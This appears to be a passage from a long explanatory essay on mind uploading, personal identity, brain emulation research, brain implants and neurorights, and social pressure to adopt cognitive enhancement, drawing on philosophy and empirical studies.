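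The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement. Suppose the robots replace 1% of Nora's brain each month. It is hard to believe that changing 1% of a brain ends a person's existence, so Nora is still Nora after one month. By the same reasoning, she is still Nora after two months, and after 100. Anyone who denies this has to say that some tiny replacement, perhaps of a single neuron, killed her. But then the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people all the time. The same replacement could also happen faster, over hours or seconds instead of years. If she survives at every speed, it would be odd for an instant replacement to kill her, and an instant replacement closely resembles the destructive scan.

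Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is Parfit's, that Nora survives as both claimants after the harmless scan, and the pessimist's is that the intermediate stages matter. For example, a ship remains the same if sailors replace its planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is much more confident about gradual uploading, which he calls the safest kind.

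He acknowledges that his argument for gradual replacement has a familiar weakness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet after enough removals there is no heap. Survival might also come in degrees, so Nora could fade out over the 100 months without dying in any particular one. The same weakness affects Kurzweil's point that living brains replace their own material all the time. But if such fading counts as dying, ordinary people may be dying in the same way, and few of them are bothered by it.

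Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two methods are equivalent for identity, so nobody has reason to prefer the gradual one. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes a type, such as a novel, from a token, such as one printed copy of it. He accepts that uploading would destroy Nora the token, but thinks preserving Nora the type may be worth that loss. However, people who are afraid of dying are usually afraid of losing the token.

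The American philosopher Susan Schneider is more skeptical of uploading. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues against the popular idea that the mind is the brain's software. A program is abstract, like an equation, and can run on a thousand computers at once, while a person is one particular thing in one place. In 2012, she and Joseph Corabi also argued that ordinary objects move through space along a continuous path, whereas an uploaded mind would have to jump from a skull to a computer. Transferring it one neuron at a time would only divide the jump into many smaller ones.

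An optimist can reply that Nora is a process rather than a program, and that a process could continue on new hardware. If each artificial neuron sits where the old one was, nothing jumps from one place to another. Schneider's objection is stronger against a version that Chalmers also describes, in which a distant computer takes over each neuron's work through radio transmitters. She recommends humility, since nobody knows which theory of identity is true and a mistake would be fatal.

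Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 34% leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% towards a biological one and 12% towards a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, which 38% called survival and 31% called death. The 2020 edition asked about uploading, and opinion was much more negative, with 54% calling it death and 27% survival. Some respondents may have doubted that the upload would be conscious.

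### Would the copy be conscious?

If the emulation has no experiences, it hardly matters which theory of identity is right, because nobody is there to be Nora.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that the emulation would be conscious. If it weren't, Nora's consciousness would have either vanished suddenly or faded during the 100 months. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended a full inner life, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage have seen only in black and white while cheerfully describing a red sunset, because each device does just what the neuron it replaced would have done. He finds it hard to believe that someone could function normally and be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of. Simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, but he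 thinks simulating a conscious system produces consciousness, just as simulating a computer produces a computer.

The American philosopher John Searle described the frightening alternative in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As surgeons put silicon chips into a man's brain, his experience shrinks, but he hears his own voice saying that he feels fine. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it shows that Nora's testimony would be worthless, since her emulation would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was. Chalmers predicts that once people had partly uploaded friends who behaved normally, few would doubt that those friends were conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but both sides expect the friends to behave normally, so their behavior can't settle whether they are conscious.

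The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also contradicts Chalmers. Its supporters think consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware. An ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly emulated a brain, though a specially built chip might have more. The theory is very controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. If the theory is correct, the hardware of Nora's new brain matters far more than how slowly she moves into it.

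### How close is brain emulation?

Nobody is close to being able to offer Nora either scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. One of its examples of a simulation is a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably invent an answer. The same problem could arise with a more speculative idea that Chalmers discusses, in which a superintelligence rebuilds dead people from their writings, videos and medical records.

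Researchers have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, for worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. They are further behind on recording activity, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at that price, mapping a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

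In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only selected from a few behaviors, which the virtual body was already programmed to carry out. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test. One requirement is that the model have the memories of an individual fly, since without them it is only a model of flies in general.

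A later experiment gives better evidence of what wiring can do. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one female fly without training the network. The network controlled a virtual body, which steered around obstacles to 95% of the odor sources. When the researchers scrambled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the body reached 18%.

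But the wiring map left things out. In a living fly, an odor activates 5 to 10% of the main cells in the region that stores odor memories. In the model it activated 68%, and the researchers had to weaken one class of connections to 15% of its original strength to get a realistic number. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found a related problem in a model of the same region. The real wiring learned better than shuffled wiring when Liu tuned the cells' other properties freely, but worse when those properties had to fit data from real flies. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Real flies learn, so the model must be missing something. If a scan of Nora missed the same kind of thing, the emulation might have her wiring but be unable to remember her wedding.

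Optimists expect fast progress in brain emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades. It argues that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though a 2023 estimate was up to 17 years and billions of dollars. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) calls a coarse working model of the mouse brain feasible within five years. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, but it can't simulate a particular person without a human wiring map.

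Neuroscientists disagree about whether a scan could capture a person's memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the connections between neurons and their strength. But only 45.6% thought a specific memory could, even in principle, be read from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed.

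The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a perfectly preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation that reproduced its owner's long-term memory. The median estimate rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded the brain's activity while its owner was alive. The median respondent thought a human emulation was as likely as not by 2125.

Respondents were deeply split, which those medians don't show. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so hardly anyone gave an answer near the median of 41%. Only about 8% of the people they contacted replied, and one of the researchers works for a foundation concerned with biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. The survey therefore supports treating the question as open more than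 it supports an estimate of 40%.

### Feeling like somebody else

People can also stop being themselves in a looser sense. A wife who says her husband came back from the war a different man means that his character has changed, not that he is literally another person.

Changes in values seem to matter most here. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked 248 relatives of people with dementia or another degenerative brain disease how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Patients seemed most like someone else when their moral character had changed, for example when they had become dishonest or cruel. Memory loss made much less difference. The study measured how relatives judge identity, not what identity is, but it suggests that an implant that made Nora colder would trouble her family more than one that made her forgetful.

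The best evidence on brain implants comes from deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain deliver regular electrical pulses. Doctors use it mostly to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after the operation. Most could move much better afterwards, but 19 of the 29 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves.

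Other patients feel more like themselves. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some said it had brought back the person they were before their illness, or let them become themselves for the first time. Observers don't always agree with the patient. In a study of Parkinson's patients by C. J. Lewis and colleagues (2015), 22% of patients and 44% of caregivers thought the patient's personality or mood had changed.

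Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2018) think ethicists have exaggerated the problem. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very little first-hand evidence for the many claims that stimulation changes people's personality or identity. Their doubts are reasonable, because Schüpbach's figure comes from only 29 patients, too few to show how common such changes are. Patients also usually cut their medication after surgery, which can affect their mood, and Parkinson's disease itself changes people. But a lack of good studies doesn't show that changes from stimulation are rare.

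Single cases can be easier to interpret, because doctors can switch the stimulation off. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash after his operation and lost interest whenever the stimulator's battery ran down.

A Dutch case from 2004 was much more serious. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation and ran up large debts. Without it he was of sound mind but confined to bed. His doctors asked him to decide while the device was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

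A device can become part of someone's sense of self without stimulating their brain. Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tested an implant that only warned them of coming seizures. One woman felt that she and the device had become one, and she grieved when she had to give it up after its maker ran out of money.

### Choosing to become someone with different values

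The Dutch patient knew both lives before he chose, but Nora would know only her current one. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates this difficulty with an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they now have vampires' tastes. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one would change what you care about.

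The usual advice for a hard decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the best total. Paul argues that this fails here because you cannot tell how good the new life would be for you. Even if you could, you would still have to decide whose standards to use.

Suppose an upgrade would make Nora brilliant at mathematics and much less interested in her family. By her present standards, staying as she is rates 8 out of 10 and the upgrade rates 3. By the standards she would have afterwards, staying rates 2 and the upgrade rates 9. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the British philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average across a person's selves. If her present standards get a weight of w, the upgrade wins when

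3w + 9(1 − w) > 8w + 2(1 − w),

which is true when w is below 7/12, or about 58%. If both selves count equally, she should have the upgrade.

The formula makes the disagreement precise, but Nora still has to pick the weight. It assumes that the two sets of ratings are on the same scale, and it gives higher scores to upgrades that make people easy to please. If the chip also made her delighted with whatever she became, her later rating would go up, though most people would find that delight suspicious.

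Some of Paul's critics, including Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa (2015), answer that people can learn about a new life from those who already live it, as future parents do from parents. This is reasonable advice about having children but much less useful for radical enhancement, because the first volunteers would have nobody to ask, and later ones would be asking people whose standards the enhancement had already changed. Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like, since you can't know whether you would enjoy it.

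Being able to switch the implant off would help more than testimony. If Nora could turn it on for a month and then off, she could judge the month by her old standards, provided that she remembered it and the implant had no lasting effects. Neuron-by-neuron replacement and destructive scans cannot be tried this way.

### Agar's case for staying human

Agar supports moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he compares radical enhancement to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with duplicates who are content with the change. The duplicates' contentment gives someone who is still human no reason to join them. Similarly, Nora could know she would be glad of the upgrade afterwards and still reasonably refuse it, because it would destroy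 her attachment to what she values now.

He also thinks that people value some achievements because they are on a human scale. Spectators care about a marathon runner's time even though a motorcycle is faster, because they can imagine running the race themselves. When only the result matters, as with curing a disease, machines can do the work without anyone becoming a machine.

One objection is that a child could use the same reasoning to refuse to grow up, since she will lose interest in her dolls, yet most people think growing up is good for her. Agar's argument is best understood as showing that people may refuse, not that those who accept are making a mistake. It also assumes that Nora can refuse without falling hopelessly behind those who accept, which Altman and Musk deny.

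Agar's separate argument against uploading, directed at Kurzweil, resembles a bet. Nobody can be certain that an upload is conscious, and by the time uploading works, medicine should also offer people long and healthy biological lives. If Nora uploads and the optimists are right, she gains something over an already good life, but if they are wrong, she dies. So he thinks she should say no.

The strength of the argument depends on Nora's chance of surviving the scan and on how good life as an upload would be compared with the life she would give up. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of surviving, uploading is worth the risk only if life as an upload would be at least 1.67 times as good for her (1 ÷ 0.6). With centuries of healthy life ahead of her, she might well doubt that it would be. If she had only a week to live, even a 5% chance might look attractive.

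## Who would control a brain connected to AI?

A memory implant would leave Nora the same person, but a company would write its software and decide how long to support it. Nobody can buy one yet, and today's brain-computer interfaces mostly help paralyzed people use a computer or speak. But AI already helps turn brain signals into actions in these devices, so it is unclear how much of the result is the user's own doing.

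### What implants have done for patients

About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, and at least 21 of them have Neuralink's, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). In 2024, Musk predicted that Neuralink would have a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

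Neuralink's surgical robot inserts fine threads carrying about 1,000 electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. When a paralyzed user tries to move a hand, software translates the activity of neurons near the electrodes into cursor movements. Some users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements linked to letters, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's own publications. No regulator has approved the device.

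In October 2026 Neuralink announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, and claimed that most able-bodied people score lower. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, warns that laboratories use different tasks and that the figure comes from the company. A reduction in retraining may matter more to patients. Because brain signals drift, users had to retrain the software for about ten minutes a day, but some now need only ten minutes a week.

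The most impressive speech result comes from one man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the man has used his implant for two years without researchers present and works full time. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that, in another study, a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. The study's second participant was slower.

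The hardware still fails. Synchron, a New York company, avoids open brain surgery by sliding a mesh tube of electrodes through a vein in the neck. Ten people received the first version of the implant. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company was preparing the large trial it needs for US approval. By November, Synchron had paused trials of the second version because the cable carrying the signals performed badly, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron says it found no safety problem.

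It is too early to know how safe any of these implants are over many years. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete.

### What companies promise healthy people

The implants restored part of an ability these patients had lost. That is a great benefit, but it doesn't show that an implant can make a healthy person think faster or remember more. Neuralink's record is close to the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human thought and action, though the two measures aren't identical. Musk predicted in October that Neuralink's users would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years, but the company hasn't published a date or target for this.

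Merge Labs, which Altman backs, is more openly interested in enhancement. It raised $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. It said it wanted to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, without implanting anything in brain tissue. Its stated aims include restoring lost abilities and helping people create things alongside advanced AI.

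Merge has not yet shown a working device or said which products it will offer. Infobae reports that the nonprofit it grew out of had used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. This kind of ultrasound measures blood flow, which changes shortly after neurons become active, so its signal is slower and less direct than an electrode's. That is presumably one reason Merge is interested in molecules.

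Kurzweil has joined Subsense, a startup that wants users to inhale nanoparticles through the nose and control them with a magnetic headset. The company displayed a headset that did not work at the event announcing his role, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

### Saying what the user only thought

Most speech implants detect attempts to speak. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford tested whether implants could also decode inner speech, the silent voice in which many people talk to themselves. Their four participants had severe paralysis or speech problems and already had electrodes in the motor cortex. When participants imagined saying sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the software got up to 74% of the words right.

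If errors were independent, a device that decodes each word with 74% accuracy would get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 5% of the time (0.74^10), compared with 90% for a device that is 99% accurate.

The researchers also asked participants to count colored shapes on a screen, and found traces of the numbers in the participants' brain activity even though nobody had told them to imagine speaking. So an implant could pick up words that its user meant to keep private. The team tried two safeguards. In one, they trained the decoder to ignore inner speech. In the other, they kept the decoder locked until the user thought of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognized more than 98% of the time.

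Neuralink is also testing software that detects when someone intends to speak, so that the user no longer has to press a button, as CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports. This helps people who are losing the last of their muscle control, but the button also gave users a reliable way to stay silent. Neuralink's rival Paradromics says that its recordings can distinguish attempted, imagined and heard speech, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. That distinction would be a good safeguard, but the claim is the company's own, and its trial had only just begun.

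The American philosopher Donald Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) can help determine whether speech produced by a brain implant is the user's own act. Davidson argued that an event is a person's act if it can be described as something she did intentionally, even if it was also something she didn't intend. Hamlet intentionally stabs the man behind the curtain without knowing it is Polonius, so killing Polonius is his act. Similarly, if a woman tries to say "ship" through an implant and it produces "sheep", she has said the wrong word. But if the implant voices an insult that she only thought, saying it was not her act, because she never tried to speak.

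Secret mind reading is still a remote danger for people without implants, which can record all day. УНІАН's *Штучний інтелект навчився читати думки* describes an AI system that uses MRI scans to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. Its makers trained it on eight people who each viewed about 9,000 images, and it once mistook a cake for three sandwiches. Adapting it to a new person takes another hour of scanning, which that person would notice.

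### Finishing a word or a movement

Decoders also estimate what the user intends. A speech implant typically uses a language model to pick the most likely words from noisy signals, and Neuralink has shown a cursor that predicts the user's target and jumps to it. A participant who tried the company's newly trained software for ordinary cursor movements said it "felt effortless", according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. This suggests the software is comfortable to use, but an action can feel effortless either because the software followed the user's intention perfectly or because it made most of the choices.

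Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how much an AI "copilot" helps people control devices with their brain signals. Four people, one of them paralyzed, wore electrode caps and tried to steer a cursor or a robotic arm. The AI combined their brain signals with information about the task, such as where objects were. With its help, the paralyzed participant hit targets 3.9 times as often and could move blocks with the arm, which he could not do without the AI.

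Those movements are still his if he chose the block and could have stopped the arm. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A copilot seems to meet this standard if its user understands it, accepts it and can override it. It fails if it keeps reaching for the most likely block when the user wants an unusual one.

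Speech is harder. Suppose a woman tries to say "no, tired" and the AI says, "No thank you, I'm a little tired today." She might be grateful, but if the AI always makes her polite, her family may never find out that she is angry. Accuracy scores don't catch this problem, because they measure how well the output matches the words she was trying to say and aren't designed to judge a whole reply that the AI composed. For a marriage vow, a contract or a confession, she should at least be able to read the sentence and reject it before anyone else hears it.

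### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Deep brain stimulators send signals into the brain, unlike the devices described so far, which only read them. Newer stimulators automatically control when they do so. Carina Oehrn and colleagues (2024) compared a self-adjusting stimulator with the best constant setting in four people with Parkinson's disease, who did not know which one they were getting. The self-adjusting version roughly halved the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom. Medtronic won US approval for a system of this kind in 2025.

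An implant that controls a mood raises more doubt about who is acting than one that controls a tremor. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) treated a woman whose severe depression had resisted other treatments. They found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and programmed an implant to deliver a short burst of stimulation whenever that pattern appeared. She improved quickly and stayed better for months. She was the only patient, so the result is weak evidence of how often the treatment would work.

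Suppose a woman has a device that stimulates her brain to treat depression. If she accepted an invitation after a burst of stimulation, the decision would still be hers, because she would have her own reasons for going, just as she would if a pill had made her feel better. But somebody has to choose how much sadness the device should allow. A threshold that relieves her depression might also blunt her grief at a funeral, and she might not notice. She would have more control if she could see when the device acted and help set the threshold while it was off.

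### Updates, fees and a second product

The maker of a brain implant can change its software at any time after surgery. This helped Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh. About 85% of the electrode threads in his brain came loose, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, and the company restored his control of the cursor with a remote update. The same access would let a maker remove a feature, change what the AI suggests or add an advertisement. There is no evidence that Neuralink has done any of these things, but a user who cannot move would have little power to object.

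Subscriptions would add to that power. Neuralink pays its trial participants' costs, so its trials do not test what happens when someone cannot afford the next monthly fee. Owners would be much freer with an implant that kept working without payments or a connection to its maker.

The maker may also want to sell the user other products. According to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación*, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours with one trial participant in October and built a prototype that lets him start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and a task. The agent is based on Grok, the chatbot from another of Musk's companies. CHIP Polska notes that Neuralink has published no figures on accuracy or reliability. For a man who cannot speak or type, this could be wonderful, but it would also put one businessman in charge of both the device that reads the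 user's intentions and the AI that carries them out. Merge and OpenAI could create a similar arrangement. The simplest protection would be a right to connect the implant to any AI the user prefers.

### When the company goes away

More than 350 blind people received retinal implants from Second Sight, a Californian company. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to electrodes in the eye, which let users see flashes of light and rough shapes. In 2020 the company nearly collapsed and laid off most of its staff. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* (2022) that many users heard nothing about it. One woman's implant had already failed permanently while she was changing trains in the New York subway. Another user needed an MRI scan but could not reach the company to ask whether it would be safe with his implant.

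The woman who grieved for her epilepsy implant was Rita Leggett, an Australian who took part in a 15-person trial by a company called NeuroVista. The implant's warnings gave her time to take medication and get somewhere safe. When the company ran out of money, she and her husband offered to buy the implant and considered remortgaging their house, but surgeons removed it. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook (2023) argued that removing a device that has become part of a person may violate that person's human rights.

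Leggett had agreed to a trial that would end, and an implant can become dangerous without maintenance. But she consented before she knew what living with the device would be like, which is the problem Paul raises about transformative choices. Safety also cannot have been the only obstacle to her keeping the device, since a solvent company could have maintained it.

More than 700 people had a stimulator for cluster headaches from Autonomic Technologies, which closed in 2019. One of them, a German trained in electrical engineering, has kept his working by repairing the equipment himself, which most patients couldn't do.

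No one tried to control the patients in these cases, but they depended on companies that could fail, and they had no claim to spare parts, technical documents or continued care. Regulators could require makers to set aside money before the first operation for maintaining and removing the devices, and to release their designs if they close. These rules would raise costs and might keep some small companies out of the field, so public health services might have to help pay.

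### Rights for the brain

Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights for these problems in 2017. Mental privacy would stop others from obtaining or using information from people's brains without consent. Mental integrity would protect people from unauthorized and harmful changes to their brain activity. Cognitive liberty would let people use or refuse such technology. Psychological continuity would protect people's sense of identity from changes they had not agreed to.

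Lawmakers have so far done most to protect data.

| Law or standard | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021 | Changes the constitution to require legal protection for brain activity and brain data | Leaves the details to later laws |
| Colorado, 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive and requires consent to use it | Applies only to data used to identify people |
| California, 2024 | Lets people limit how companies use their neural data | They usually have to ask first |
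| Montana, 2025 | Extends the state's rules on genetic data to neural data | Concerns data and not changes to the brain |
| UNESCO recommendation, November 2025 | Asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against non-medical use in children | Is not binding |
| Connecticut, in force since July 2026 | Requires consent to use data from the brain and spinal cord | Leaves out signals from other nerves |

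Consumer privacy laws like Colorado's and California's generally exempt data collected in medical care and clinical trials, which other rules cover. These laws therefore protect someone who buys a brain-sensing headset more than they protect Neuralink's trial participants, whose recordings the company used to train its software.

A court case has tested Chile's constitutional protection. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the constitutional change, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and found that he could not export his brain data without a paid license. In 2023 the supreme court ordered the company to delete his data.

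The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz (2022) thinks new rights of this kind are mostly unnecessary. International law already protects freedom of thought absolutely, and the European Union's charter has included a right to mental integrity since 2000. He worries that a long list of overlapping rights would weaken existing ones, and would treat the brain as special when companies can learn just as much about people's minds from phones. Supporters of the new rights answer that courts have hardly ever applied freedom of thought to technology, so it is unclear what it forbids.

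Bublitz is right about the principles. A company that published a patient's inner speech would violate her privacy under almost any existing account of privacy, and the Chilean judges relied on older rights as well as the new text. But a general right doesn't specify whether a decoder needs a lock, or who should replace a battery when a company goes bankrupt. Lawmakers could settle both questions with detailed rules, whether or not they also declare new rights.

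## Could people refuse these benefits?

A right to refuse brain technology would stop a company or government from forcing an implant on anyone, but people without implants could still lose their jobs to people who have them. Altman expects many people to live much as they do now while others "plug in", but he doesn't discuss how the first group would fare alongside the second.

Amodei worries that people who make poor decisions will reject the technology that would improve their decisions, and then fall further behind until they form an underclass. He rejects coercion and would rather improve people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He also expects the problem to fade, because people complain about new technology but nearly always adopt it when they can choose individually.

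This doesn't help someone who wants to refuse. People may adopt a technology because they like it or because living without it has become too hard, and adoption rates don't show which. Better explanations help only people who refuse because they misunderstand the technology, and someone could understand a memory implant and still not want one. Refusal doesn't always become less common over time. In the 2024–25 school year, 3.6% of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, the highest share on record.

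### When other people accept

Suppose two equally good lawyers are competing for promotion, and each can buy a drug that sharpens concentration. A lawyer who takes it gains 1 because she enjoys thinking clearly, but loses 2 from the price and side effects. If her rival doesn't take it, she gains another 3 by getting ahead and the rival loses 3.

If neither lawyer takes the drug, both end at 0. If only one takes it, she ends at 2 (1 + 3 − 2) and her rival at −3. If both take it, neither gets ahead and each ends at −1. Each lawyer therefore does better by taking it whatever the other does, since 2 is better than 0 and −1 is better than −3. But both would have preferred a world without the drug, where each would have ended at 0 instead of −1.

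More generally, let *a* be the benefit that doesn't depend on rank, *r* the benefit of getting ahead and *c* the cost. The trap exists when

a < c < a + r.

Other enhancements produce very different results. The table compares the drug with a cure that costs 2 and gives its user 5, and with an enhancement that costs 2 and gives its user 1 and the other person 2.

| | Neither takes it | Only one takes it | Both take it |
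|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for getting ahead | 0 each | Taker 2, refuser −3 | −1 each |
| Cure for a disease | 0 each | Taker 3, refuser 0 | 3 each |
| Enhancement that helps others | 0 each | Taker −1, refuser 2 | 1 each |

A person who refuses the cure forgoes its benefit, but her neighbor's decision to accept it doesn't make her worse off. In the last row, a person is even better off refusing, because she benefits from the other person's enhancement without bearing the burden of enhancement herself.

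Buchanan argued in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that many enhancements belong in that last row. A stronger immune system makes a person less likely to infect others, and a cleverer scientist may invent something that everyone uses. He compares enhancements to literacy, which is worth more to each reader when others can read too. Social pressure also isn't always a reason to object, as literacy shows. Life is much harder for an illiterate person in a society of readers, but few people would give up writing for that reason.

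In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Savulescu argues that offering an enhancement isn't coercive if people can keep the status quo. Someone who refuses a cure keeps it, but the second lawyer can't, because once her rival takes the drug, refusing it leaves her at −3 instead of 0. Nobody has forced her to take the drug, but she has lost the option she wanted. An article in The Conversation makes the same complaint about students who take pills to get better results, arguing that people would have to "transcend in order to conform".

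### How strong the pressure is in practice

So far most students have managed to refuse stimulants. Sean Esteban McCabe and colleagues (2005) surveyed nearly 11,000 students at 119 American colleges and found that 4.1% had used prescription stimulants without a prescription in the past year. At individual colleges the figure ranged from zero to 25%, and it was higher where admission was more competitive. This fits the idea that competition encourages use, but students at selective colleges differ in other ways too.

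The pills may also be too weak to create much pressure to take them. When Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults stimulants or a placebo before hard puzzles, people tried harder on the drugs but their solutions were slightly worse. A drug that improved people's results would be harder to turn down.

In elite sport, some drugs improve performance and prizes depend entirely on rank. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues (2018) surveyed athletes at the 2011 world championships in athletics, using a method that concealed which of them had admitted doping, and estimated that about 44% had doped in the past year. Drug tests at the event caught about 0.5%. Other researchers think careless answers inflated the estimate, but even if the true figure were half as high, the ban would often be failing. Athletes' willingness to dope does have limits. When James Connor and colleagues (2013)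 asked 212 athletes whether they would take an illegal drug that guaranteed success but killed them after five years, two said yes.

Social media provides the clearest evidence that other people's choices can trap us. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it. But the same students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave. Widespread use of TikTok therefore didn't mean that students were glad it existed.

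A tax could free the two lawyers from the pressure to take the drug. Taking it leaves each of them 2 better off whatever the other does, so a tax above 2 would make both refuse. A ban would have the same effect if it worked, though doping in sport shows how hard a ban can be to enforce. Both measures would also stop people who wanted the drug for its own sake.

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) adds a reason to ban some enhancements even when they have large benefits. He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as phones. Some could not be updated, because doctors would have to alter an embryo or implant a device while a child's brain was still adaptable. People would be ahead of everyone else for two or three years in their early twenties and spend the rest of their lives falling behind younger rivals. He calls this an "enhanced rat race", which longer lives would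 make worse.

Sparrow concedes that his argument fails if enhancements improve slowly, or if people can easily replace old ones. The argument would also be much weaker if AI did nearly all the work, because people would no longer compete for jobs, though they would still compete for partners, status and political office.

### The freedom to change or stay the same

In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify one's body or leave it alone. He derives it from the more familiar rights to live and seek happiness. Exercising those rights requires freedom to act, which is worth little to people if somebody else controls their bodies. Since people have different ideas of happiness, some will need to change their bodies to pursue it and others will need to keep them as they are.

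Sandberg thinks a right to choose whether to modify oneself would protect people who refuse better than a ban on forced treatment. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including some who have made their disability part of who they are. If the law banned only force, the official could still call them irresponsible and a waste of public money, so they would also need protection from discrimination. He also expects support for a ban to weaken as new treatments become familiar, whereas people who want to modify themselves would always have a reason to defend the broader right.

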